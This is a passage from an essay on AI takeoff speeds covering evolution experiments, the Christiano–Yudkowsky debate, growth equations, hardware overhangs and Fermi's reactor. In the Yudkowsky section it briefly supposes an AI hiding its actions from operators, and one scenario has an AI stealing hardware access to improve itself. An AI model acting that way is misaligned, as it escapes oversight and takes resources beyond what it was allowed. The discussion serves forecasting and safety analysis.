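No particular simpler function was essential for evolving EQU. Each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 organisms that first performed EQU, although every parent could perform at least four. So a technology may need many useful predecessors without needing any particular one. With the adders, however, removing a single goal stopped the search.

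In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had appeared one step earlier and harmed the organism. One of these mutations destroyed the NAND function and cut the organism's expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two individuals ever carried that genotype, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. Blind search can therefore get through steps that bring no immediate benefit if there are few enough of them.

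EQU also appeared abruptly at the end of the long series of useful steps. In 19 of the 23 populations, the first organism with EQU differed by a single mutation from a parent that could not perform it at all. In the lineage just described, that mutation increased the reward eightfold, because the organism gained a factor of 32 for EQU and lost a factor of 4 for another function. We can learn little about real technology from the size of this jump, because Lenski and colleagues chose the scale of rewards.

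### What a planner can skip

Both experiments support the premise for a search that cannot look ahead. Natural selection keeps what helps now, and has no way of saving a useless part for later. Human designers can do that, and Lenski and colleagues gave a small demonstration of it in the same paper. They wrote by hand a program of 19 instructions that performs EQU. They knew what they wanted and how to get it, so their early drafts did not have to earn anything. The 50 populations with a reward only for EQU never found such a program, although they tried about a billion genotypes between them. (The comparison flatters the programmers a little, since an organism also has to copy itself and theirs did not.)

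Arthur and Polak likewise point out that engineers already know how to design efficient circuits for logical functions. They also used foresight in their own experiment, putting the full adder on the short list because they knew it would help. The computer's search would have run the same way whether or not customers would have paid for a full adder. A laboratory could draw up a similar list of milestones and fund the work until it reached the last one, without selling anything on the way. The search needed feedback on its intermediate steps, which can come from either sales or laboratory tests.

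The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, shows that people will pursue a technology even without useful intermediate products. An online essay, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, uses nuclear weapons as its clearest case of a technology that does nothing until many breakthroughs come together. Without some of those breakthroughs, the project would have had only "mostly-useless metal". The government funded it anyway because physicists could give good reasons to expect a bomb.

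AI researchers have to learn so much by training systems that their work is closer to blind search than those physicists' work was, and they will probably need many intermediate systems. But test scores can be enough to justify these systems, so we can't conclude from the experiments that anyone outside the laboratory will use them.

### A slightly worse machine first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that people who can plan will want useful intermediate systems because such systems are profitable. This argument does not rely on blind search. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the essay as reviving some of Robin Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Yudkowsky later answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

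Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. So the most capable systems will arrive in a world that their predecessors have already changed. His doubling criterion is a way to test this forecast.

He also argues that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because the owner would earn absurd profits for six months. If investors behave this way at every stage, a series of profitable systems would come before the one that could take over the world.

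The history of technology offers some initial support for the argument. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* suggests that if people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well after 0.9 years, because most technologies combine many small innovations and still work tolerably without a few of them. The fifteenth-century arquebus, for example, was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later. The essay allows for exceptions where a technology needs all its pieces at once, or where so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row. It attributes the sudden success of the Wright brothers' aircraft mostly to the small number of people working on flight. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*,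 researchers at AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, though they regard the question as open.

However, Christiano's conclusion also depends on competition, because a single project far ahead of the rest could pass through the intermediate stages in private. Investors must recognise the weaker system's value in time and pay for it as soon as it would be profitable, and users must be able to adopt it before its successor arrives.

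Above all, the argument requires that usefulness not rise too steeply with ability. Suppose that spending on the largest AI system doubles every six months. If usefulness is proportional to spending, the best system two years earlier is a sixteenth as useful as the final one. If the final system could take over the world, a sixteenth of that power would be hard to overlook. But if usefulness rises with the tenth power of spending, even the system from six months earlier is only about a thousandth as useful. Usefulness rises smoothly in both cases, and there is always a slightly cheaper system. The argument therefore has to assume a gradual rise, which is a stronger assumption than the absence of sudden jumps.

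Christiano expects gradual progress mainly because people aim at usefulness. Chimpanzees are an apparent counterexample, since their brains resemble ours but they have had nothing like our effect on the world. He replies that evolution selected for individual reproductive success rather than usefulness. The ability to do science came as a side effect, so there was no reason for it to improve smoothly. He expects AI developers to select for usefulness directly and to give up other qualities, such as speed, to get it early.

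Foresight can lead people to fund steps that are useless on their own, as the builders of the atomic bomb did, because they expect a large payoff at the end. It can also lead companies to look for smaller payoffs that they can collect sooner. Which of these happens depends on whether smaller payoffs exist, and for the bomb there were hardly any.

### The first AlphaFold

Yudkowsky expects that after any sudden takeoff, people will be able to look back and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. But he objects that these precursors may not have mattered much.

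One of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. The first version foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of working out a protein's shape. In 2021 he thought that neither had had much effect outside the laboratory, since scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time waiting for approval.

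He thinks Christiano is wrong to infer that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. A system with 19 of the 20 key insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to earlier AI techniques but played far better than the trend would have suggested. The value of the same ability can also vary greatly with circumstances. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its actions from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, but one that could hide everything might act. In self-improvement, a small difference in ability could determine whether each round of improvements leads to a larger or smaller one.

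Yudkowsky also asks for historical cases that support Christiano's view. He knows of no company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has a tenth of its market value. He also knows of no digital currency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are weaker than they seem because people choose a marketplace or a currency partly because others already use it, so a close rival can do badly even if its technology is almost as good.

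AlphaFold is a better example because the two versions differed in how well they worked. Laboratories could not replace their measurements with predictions until the predictions were accurate enough. But AlphaFold has one main job, while a more general AI would have thousands of possible jobs, some of which tolerate many errors and some hardly any. If it became good enough for a few of them at a time, its total usefulness could rise gradually even though each job went from impossible to possible quite suddenly.

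Yudkowsky answers that AI might not become able to do these jobs a few at a time. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. He infers that some designs bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one before narrower systems have had much effect. Christiano can fairly reply that evolution did not select for the narrower abilities. That removes a reason to expect usefulness to rise steeply, but it does not show that a gradual rise is possible.

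Some evidence since then supports Christiano. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, foreshadowed a great deal without transforming society. Companies have since sold its successors to very large numbers of users, so weaker systems have been worth paying for long before anyone built the machine that Good described. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that a company might make a lot of money by selling superhuman translation for six months. But he did not think that would double the world economy, because language is only one of the barriers to trade and migration.

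Earlier and weaker versions of an extremely capable AI are therefore likely, and so are some profits from them. Showing that they would have large effects on the world requires a separate argument about how usefulness rises with ability and how much time passes between one system and the next. Christiano says that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky complains that Christiano takes "before" to mean five years when it could mean five days. Christiano did expect a gap of years between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI. The simulations of circuits and digital organisms can't tell us how long the gap would be, because a simulation step doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months.

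## What growth equations say when new technology is made from old

A simulation step has no fixed length, but growth equations can describe change in years. One short equation covers most of the possibilities:

dM/dt = aM^(1+b).

Here M is the stock of technology, t is time, and a is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The left side is how fast the stock grows. Dividing both sides by M gives its growth rate, aM^b, so the exponent b determines how the growth rate changes as technology accumulates.

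If b = 0, the growth rate stays constant and the stock grows exponentially. If b = 1, doubling the stock also doubles its growth rate. If b = −0.5, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 30 percent, so technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. People make new technology from old in all three cases, so dependence on earlier technology is compatible with any of them.

### The time left

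If b is above zero, the equation has a finite-time singularity, and its date follows from today's growth rate. Call today's stock M₀. Separating the variables and integrating from today onwards gives

(M₀^(−b) − M^(−b)) / b = at.

As M rises without limit, M^(−b) falls to zero, so t approaches 1/(abM₀^b). Since aM₀^b is today's growth rate, this means that

time left = 1/(b × growth rate).

At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, the formula gives the following:

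| b | Time left | Time until growth reaches 30 percent a year | Growth of the stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No singularity | Never | – |
| 0.5 | 67 years | 60 years | 100 times |
| 1 | 33 years | 30 years | 10 times |
| 3 | 11 years | 10 years | 2.2 times |

These figures illustrate the formula and aren't forecasts. Three percent is a familiar growth rate for economic output, and nobody knows the value of b for technology as a whole.

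Steeper feedback means less warning. With b = 3, people would have ten years between ordinary growth and growth of 30 percent, and technology would little more than double in that time. Growth would have been 1 percent a year only 22 years ago, compared with 67 years ago if b = 1. In either case, anyone who kept good records could see the acceleration, because the stock's doubling time would shrink every year, by about eight months with b = 1 and about two years with b = 3.

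The emulated researchers who ran on their own chips are an example of b = 1, where M is the speed of their chips. At its initial growth rate, that speed would double every eighteen months, so the formula gives the limit of about 26 months found earlier.

Ord shows where such an exponent could come from in AI research. He starts from a standard economic model in which twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much, because they duplicate one another's work, and ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of hardware, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The exponent b is then λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and gets smaller the more researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above zero and measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

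So b is always below 1 in this model, and it is negative if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough. The time left is therefore longer than 1 divided by the growth rate. This minimum can still be short, because software can improve much faster than 3 percent a year. If efficiency were now growing at a rate that would double it in a year, the minimum would be about seventeen months.

Small changes in the assumptions can change b a lot. Aaron, a theorist and self-described outside observer of the debate, wrote a toy model in which an AI does research at a speed equal to its intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially if it is proportional to the research done so far, but if it rises only with the logarithm of that research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. A commenter replied that a clever trick more often raises efficiency by 10 percent than by a fixed amount, which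 Aaron accepted he hadn't thought of. If every discovery multiplies intelligence by the same factor, his model becomes the case b = 1, with a singularity.

### More combinations than anyone can try

One reason to expect b to be above zero is that people often invent things by combining older ones. Thomas Edison said he got the idea of an electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, a hundred ideas 4,950 and a thousand ideas 499,500. If a fixed share of all pairs yields an invention each year, ten times as many ideas lead to about a hundred times as many inventions, so b is about 1. If each invention needs three ideas, b is about 2, and if each needs four, b is about 3.

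The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on the idea that new technology is made from old in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared ideas to plants that a breeder cross-pollinates to get new varieties, which the breeder can cross again (recounted in Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, *Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026). Weitzman did not conclude that growth must explode, because the number of possible combinations soon outruns people's capacity to try them, and that capacity then limits growth.

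Suppose researchers can test 1,000 pairs of existing technologies a year and one in a hundred works. They will find ten new technologies a year whether 5,000 or five million pairs remain untested, so the stock of technologies grows linearly. If the number of pairs they can test each year rises in proportion to the stock, the stock grows exponentially. A singularity requires testing capacity to grow faster than the stock.

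AI might provide that capacity, but a model by Bazzichi and colleagues suggests that it can also make firms more cautious. In the model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but bring larger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors, so a successful firm has less time to profit before one of them replaces its product. Once AI does more than a certain share of the research tasks, firms may choose closer, safer combinations. Knowledge may still grow faster because innovations arrive more often, or its growth may speed up at first and then slow down. The model and its numerical simulation don't settle which will happen.

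### Ten items and their pairs

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation based on this idea (the letters stand for the theory of the adjacent possible):

M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ α_i C(M(t), i).

The symbols have the following meanings:

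- M(t) is the number of existing items at step t, and M(t+1) is the number one step later.
- μ is the fraction of items that disappear at each step.
- i is the number of items that go into a combination, from 2 up to M(t).
- C(M(t), i) is the number of different ways to choose i items from M(t).
- α_i is the share of those combinations that produce a new item in one step. It is usually smaller for larger combinations, which are harder to make work.
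- Σ means that we add up the results for every size of combination.

For a small example, start with ten items, allow only pairs, and let nothing disappear. One pair in a hundred produces something new at each step. The ten items form 45 pairs, so the first step adds 0.45 items on average and brings the total to 10.45. These form 49.4 pairs, so the second step adds 0.49 items and brings the total to 10.94. Continuing in the same way gives this table:

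| Step | Items | Possible pairs | Items added in the next step | Growth in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 17.7 | 147 | 1.5 | 8.3% |
| 20 | 68.8 | 2,330 | 23 | 34% |
| 23 | 223 | 24,900 | 249 | 111% |
| 25 | 1,584 | 1.25 million | 12,540 | 792% |
| 27 | About 1 million | | | |

The stock doesn't double in the first ten steps. On a graph that reaches a million, the line would look flat until about step 25 and then go almost straight up. But the growth rate rises from the beginning, so anyone who looks at percentages can see the run-up. If only one pair in a thousand worked, the same climb would take roughly ten times as long.

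With b = 1 and growth of 4.5 percent, the time-left formula puts the singularity at about step 22. The table has no singularity there. The stock at step 22 is only 134, because it grows in steps and no finite number of finite additions can reach infinity. Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity only if its rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. Rounds that halve each time, like those of the emulated researchers, shrink quickly enough, but rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on do not, because their lengths add up to infinity.

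Ord concludes that accelerating growth normally doesn't lead to a singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is finite at every date, though many readers of the economic literature would suspect a singularity from the first three months. Whether there is a singularity matters less for society than for mathematics, because growth can be very fast without one. In the example with pairs, the stock still goes from 134 to a million in five steps.

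### One chance per pair

The example also makes the generous assumption that every pair gets a new chance at every step, even if it has failed twenty times or has already led to an invention. If each pair instead gets only one chance, the 45 original pairs produce 0.45 new items, the few new pairs this creates produce about 0.04 more, and the stock stops growing at about 10.5.

With one chance per pair, the result depends on the starting stock. If we start with 50 items, growth stalls at about 90. If we start with 51, the stock passes 100 at half an item per step and then accelerates without limit. Growth slows at first in both cases, so an observer in the second case could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the early figures.

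Cortês and colleagues noticed that their equation produces the same items repeatedly. When every combination succeeds, they could correct for this, and the correction made little difference. A stock of two items grows to 3, 6 and then 59 with the correction, and to 3, 7 and then 127 without it. They found no simple correction for the realistic case, in which only some combinations succeed. The example with one chance per pair suggests that repetition can then determine whether there is an explosion.

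Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner, in *Towards a physics of evolution*, found a similar division in a model where only a limited number of things can ever exist. A fixed, random list determines which pairs produce something. If productive pairs are rare or the starting stock is small, invention soon stops. Above a certain boundary, each new item allows so many further combinations that nearly everything possible eventually gets made, and the rise ends because hardly anything remains to invent. Removing enough items at once can set off a cascade of losses, because other items needed them as ingredients.

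### Plateaus and sudden ends

The stock of items grows much faster when combinations can be any size than when only pairs are allowed. If every combination works, two items become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. Cortês and colleagues find that the explosion comes after 85 steps if only one combination in a hundred works at each step, and after 7,800 steps if one in ten thousand works. The stock barely changes for most of the time before the explosion.

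They explain this with a simple argument. A new item can replace an old one in any combination, so each extra item at least doubles the number of possible combinations and at least halves the average wait for the next item. Two items form a single pair, which takes about 100 steps on average to succeed if its chance is one in a hundred at each step. The later waits average at most 50 steps, 25 steps and so on, so all the waits add up to at most about 200 steps. The explosion actually came sooner because the number of combinations more than doubles with each new item.

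In this model, losing old items only delays the explosion unless the loss is fast enough to stop growth altogether. With two items and a success rate of one in a hundred, the stock dies out if more than 0.5 percent of it is lost per step and explodes if less is lost. Even a loss of 0.4999 percent per step only delays the explosion from step 85 to step 686.

Cortês and colleagues derive approximate formulas and check them by computer. Steel and colleagues prove theorems about a version with chance events and continuous time. They prove that if no items disappear, the stock is certain to explode within a finite time. If items can disappear, the stock either explodes or dies out, and never settles at a steady level. In their ten simulations with a loss of 1 percent per step, the stock exploded in seven and died out in three.

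In another of their examples, which starts with ten items and no losses, the explosion comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12. Someone who knew the rules and the numbers could therefore predict its date to within about 10 percent, much more accurately than someone who saw only the growth curve.

Cortês and colleagues give a worrying example of this. In their model, people also create new items by improving single ones, which makes the stock grow by 1 percent per step. Combinations succeed at a rate of only one in a million. The stock grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 200 steps, until it reaches about 17 items. Then combinations become the main source of growth and the stock explodes. According to the paper, the exponential phase gives essentially no warning of this.

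The growth rate does rise slightly before the explosion. When the stock reaches 13, about twenty steps beforehand, combinations account for about 6 percent of its growth, which raises the growth rate from 1 percent to about 1.06 percent. A perfect record would show this, but nobody would notice it in real economic data. A long period of steady growth is therefore no assurance that growth will stay steady, because a process too weak to measure can be growing much faster than the stock as a whole.

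### How fast old technologies fall out of use

So far, losing old items has either wiped out the stock or made little difference. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, reach a different result by making obsolescence depend on progress. In their model, each invention needs k earlier ones, and older technologies are less likely to go into new combinations. They measure a technology's age by how many others people have invented since.

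They first suppose that technologies age slowly, so that the chance of using one falls in proportion to its age raised to the power −γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The amount of usable technology then grows in proportion to N^(1−γ), where N is the number of all inventions ever made. Because each invention needs k usable ingredients, inventions arrive at a speed proportional to N^(k(1−γ)). Compared with the equation for M, this means that b = k(1−γ) − 1. A singularity therefore appears if

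k > 1/(1−γ).

If nothing ages, γ is 0, and inventions that each need two earlier technologies are enough to produce a singularity. If γ is 0.5, a stock a hundred times as large contains only ten times as much usable technology. Inventions made from pairs then bring ordinary exponential growth, while inventions made from three earlier technologies bring a singularity with b = 0.5. In this model, needing more ingredients makes an explosion more likely, even though each invention has more prerequisites. This is because the number of possible combinations rises faster with the amount of usable technology when each combination has more ingredients.

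In the other form of ageing that Solé and colleagues consider, usefulness falls exponentially, so people forget or abandon almost everything beyond a certain age. In their worked example, a patent loses half its chance of contributing to a new one after about 350,000 newer patents. The usable stock then stops growing, however many inventions people make, and new ones arrive at a constant rate, so there is no singularity for any k. But early growth follows almost the same curve as growth towards a singularity, so we cannot tell from a good fit to that curve whether an explosion will follow.

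Obsolescence plays different roles in the two models because they differ in why technologies disappear. In the adjacent-possible equation, a fixed percentage of technologies disappears at every step, so once the stock is large enough, new combinations easily outnumber the losses. In the model by Solé and colleagues, faster invention also makes old technologies obsolete faster, so gains and losses can cancel out. Both descriptions are partly right, since new processors quickly replace old ones but engineers still use the wheel and arithmetic.

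### Patents, population and output

Roger Koppl, Kauffman and co-authors have applied the adjacent-possible equation to the growth of economic output per person, the variety of manufactured goods and the family tree of US patents. Steel and colleagues compare their model with world output over the past two thousand years, which grew very slowly until about 1850 and then rose rapidly.

The comparison is loose because Steel and colleagues match the general shape without estimating the model's parameters from the data. Many other equations have a similar shape, and even ordinary exponential growth looks flat and then steep on a long enough graph. They acknowledge that the rise could have another explanation, such as mass production and modern transport changing the growth rate. They also point out that output is a crude measure of technological complexity. For example, pumping oil in the Middle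 East adds a great deal to output using technology they consider relatively simple.

Solé and colleagues fitted their equation to US patents from 1980 onwards and got a singularity in 2027. They cautioned that choosing which part of the record to use was far from simple, and that changes at the patent office had affected the numbers. Their data end in 2010, and the fitted curve rises nearly twelvefold between then and 2026.

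Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, looked at patents again, along with world population and output. They found that patents have grown exponentially since 1900, with no singularity. In terms of b, the results of the two studies are as follows:

| Data | Fitted by | b |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Bellina and colleagues | 1 |
| World output | Bellina and colleagues | 0.5 |
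| US patents since 1900 | Bellina and colleagues | 0 |
| US patents during the industrial revolution | Solé and colleagues | About 0 |
| US patents from then until about 1990 | Solé and colleagues | About −0.5 |
| US patents in the decades before 2010 | Solé and colleagues | Between 0.5 and 1.1 |

The last row shows a range because Solé and colleagues give different values for the exponent in different places. The larger problem is that two groups can study nearly the same record and find anything from slowing growth to an imminent singularity, depending on the period they choose, so a value of b fitted this way is a poor basis for the time-left formula.

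Earlier fits have not given reliable dates either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth and predicted a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve matched population for some years afterwards, until growth slowed. Bellina and colleagues point out that the predicted date depends heavily on when the data end. A fit to the records available to Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity within 300 years, and a fit to those available to Napoleon would have predicted one within 30.

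Bellina and colleagues also offer an explanation for why patents grew only exponentially. Patent offices assign codes to the technologies an invention uses, so each patent can be treated as a combination of codes. The number of combinations rises exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes rose linearly until 1980. In their model, therefore, patents come from combining ingredients but don't become new ingredients themselves. However many combinations there are, b can be above zero only if inventions are added to the stock from which people make further inventions.

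*Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) also uses these codes. It treats the first appearance of two codes in the same patent as a possible combination that somebody has now realised, and finds traces of such combinations in the language of patents before they happen. It doesn't estimate how fast the total grows. But if people could predict which combinations would work, they would waste less of the limited capacity for testing that Weitzman described.

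### Counting items and measuring ability

In a count of patents, a new bottle cap counts as much as the transistor, so the number of inventions can grow quickly while people's abilities hardly change. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025 (Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 percent. More productive scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI, but the comparison shows that the number of papers and the variety of knowledge can move in opposite directions.

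Part of the problem disappears if ability is a fixed power of the stock. For example, if ability rises with the square of M, it grows at twice the percentage rate of M, but its exponent is b/2 instead of b. The product in the time-left formula is therefore the same whichever of the two we measure, and so is the date of the singularity.

Other measures of ability change the result more. If ability rises with the logarithm of the stock, each doubling of the stock adds the same amount. In the example with pairs, the stock doubles almost three times in the first twenty steps and about fourteen times in the next seven. Ability would still rise much faster in those last seven steps, but by far less than fifteen-thousandfold. The choice of scale also makes AI progress hard to measure. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for chess players.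 But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

A measure can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes on some type of task. If the system stops making mistakes, that time becomes infinite, but the system has only become 100 percent reliable at that type of task and could still be worse than a person at everything else.

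The equations therefore show that accumulation alone can produce a steep rise, without any machine that breaks the dependence of new technology on old. They are weaker evidence that it will. If b stays constant, a visible run-up comes first, and at a given growth rate it is three times as long with b = 1 as with b = 3. But b can change. In the model with two sources of novelty, growth was steady for about 200 steps because combinations still contributed almost nothing, and an estimate of b from those steps would have been zero.

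## How a long accumulation can end in a sudden change

Technology can accumulate visibly for a long time but have little effect until something makes it possible to use it fully. For example, the number of computers could grow for decades before anyone writes the software that takes full advantage of them.

### Hardware and text waiting for a user

An overhang is an existing stock of hardware, data or knowledge that a new system could use at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a hardware overhang, the first software to match human ability needs only a small share of the available computers, so its owners can quickly run much more of it. In a content overhang, a machine that has just learned to understand text quickly reads the whole internet. People make computers and web pages for other reasons, so both stocks grow whether or not anyone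 is close to building such a machine. An observer could easily measure both stocks but couldn't tell from their size when the machine would arrive.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objected that developers would probably have used up both stocks by then. Less capable versions of a machine come before one that reads as well as a person, and she saw no reason why they wouldn't already have read most of the internet. Likewise, if extra hardware is cheap and helpful, she expected developers to be using a lot of it already. She added that each of these gains can happen only once.

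Developers have since done roughly what she expected. They train language models on most public text, using the largest clusters of chips they can get, without waiting for a model that matches people at everything. So the overhangs have largely disappeared in the simple form that Bostrom described.

Part of the hardware overhang remains, because training a system takes far more computation than running it. If a company trains a system on its whole cluster, and each copy needs a hundred-thousandth of the cluster to run, the company can run 100,000 copies as soon as training ends. AI Impacts replies that these copies would only replace many copies of slightly worse software. Little changes if the old system did 90 percent as much useful research per copy. But if the old system could not finish a project without help and the new one can, the company gains 100,000 independent researchers at once.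 The spare hardware greatly increases the effect of such a jump in ability, but doesn't cause it.

A child learns to talk from far less language than a language model needs, so today's methods probably miss a lot of what could be learned from their training text. A much better method could find an overhang in text that every model has already been trained on. But then the sudden change would start with the new method, and we would still have to explain why no slightly worse method came first.

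Grace's point that an overhang works only once is weaker, because a single use may be enough. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI rewrites its software and buys or steals access to far more hardware. By the time these easy gains run out, it is clever enough to predict protein structures and design molecular factories. That example is less convincing now, because AlphaFold 2 has predicted protein structures without any explosion. Still, a single hundredfold gain could matter enormously if it carried a system past a threshold above which further improvements have much larger effects.

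### The last of five parts

A threshold can arise when something works only once all its parts are in place. As *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* recounts, the Wright brothers needed good wing shapes, a light enough engine and a way to control the machine in flight, and there were few intermediate stages between a glider and a powered aircraft.

Suppose a machine has five parts, each at 1 percent of the quality it needs, and engineers perfect one part per decade. If the machine's usefulness is the product of the five qualities, one bad part makes the machine nearly useless, whereas if usefulness is their average, good parts make up for bad ones.

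| Perfected parts | Usefulness if the qualities multiply | Usefulness if they average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.000001% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 60% |
| 4 | 1% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

When the qualities multiply, the fifth part adds 99 percent of the final usefulness. Customers would see almost nothing for forty years, although an engineer with a list of the parts could follow the progress. Each perfected part makes the machine a hundred times as useful, so even the growth rate of its usefulness would not show that the fifth part will matter more to customers than the first four together.

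But the end need not be sudden. When one part is missing, nearly all the gain comes while that part is being improved, which could take a week or ten years. If the fifth part improves evenly over ten years, the machine does too.

Usefulness can also rise steeply when all the parts improve together. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and an AI system can't correct its mistakes. If it gets each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finishes about 0.6 percent of its tasks. At 99 percent it finishes about 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes about 90 percent.

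People can often supply the missing part, so a technology is less likely to stay useless for long. For instance, computers helped human drivers find their way long before computers could drive. But AI Impacts notes that some of a machine's abilities are hard for people to use. A computer's fast reactions don't help a driver much if the computer can't drive safely. Similarly, a very fast AI system that needs a person to choose each experiment has to wait for that person. The system is useful before it can choose experiments itself, but much of its speed is wasted until then.

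Known thresholds also attract investment. AI Impacts imagines that guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times as useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach that speed. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would jump much less than speed. But manufacturers would need to know where the threshold is, and nobody has a complete list of the parts of general intelligence.

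Some people suspect that AI is missing only one simple insight. AI Impacts considers this a weak argument for a sudden jump, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps were still rare. Grace made a similar point about Bostrom's book, arguing that a late insight could complete almost any project, so the possibility doesn't make AI special.

### Counting neutrons in Chicago

Fermi's nuclear pile had a threshold that physicists understood very well. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons. Some of these split further atoms, and the rest escape or disappear into other material. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. If k is below 1, a single starting neutron leads to a chain with a total of

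1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 2 neutrons at k = 0.5, 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and above 1 the chain grows from one generation to the next. Each layer of graphite and uranium raised k a little, because neutrons escape less easily from a larger pile.

Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, explains how the team tracked this. Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so the pile always had some starting neutrons. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and every morning they measured its activity, A, in counts per minute.

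The activity rose towards infinity as the pile approached the critical size, which made it awkward to extrapolate. The team therefore used R²/A, where R is the pile's effective radius and A is the activity. If the material were only just good enough to sustain a reaction in an infinitely large pile, R²/A would stay constant as the pile grew. With better material, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size.

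| Layers | Activity A | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | No limit | – |

A straight line through the values of R²/A for layers 51 and 54 reproduces the prediction. It reaches zero just before layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. A line through layers 15 and 29 reaches zero near layer 49. So the first readings already showed that a threshold was coming, and the later ones showed more exactly where.

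The team also used the measurements to correct its earlier expectations. The pile stood inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth so that the team could pump out the air if the pile failed to become critical. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, the pile needed only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test* describes how, on the day of the first run, Fermi could point to where the neutron level would flatten out on the graph after each movement of the rod.

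Someone watching only for useful power would have had no such warning. By Fermi's formula, the activity at layer 54 corresponds to roughly 0.003 watts. The first self-sustaining run reached about 0.5 watts. Ten days later the team ran the pile at 200 watts, and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

The reaction was still slow after it passed the threshold. With one control rod a centimetre beyond the critical position, the neutron level took about four hours to double. Fermi reports that it doubled about once a minute with all the absorbing material out, when k was about 1.0006. Yudkowsky's figure of two minutes is for the first run. Even this was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. Yudkowsky explains that if k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled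 every tenth of a second. Each generation would have followed the last much sooner.

Yudkowsky uses k as a loose measure of how much further improvement each improvement in AI leads to. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, growth could speed up gradually across the whole economy. If it is far above 1 and an AI can quickly reinvest its gains, there is an intelligence explosion. He doesn't expect anyone to predict the threshold as precisely as Fermi did, because nobody understands thinking programs as well as Fermi understood uranium.

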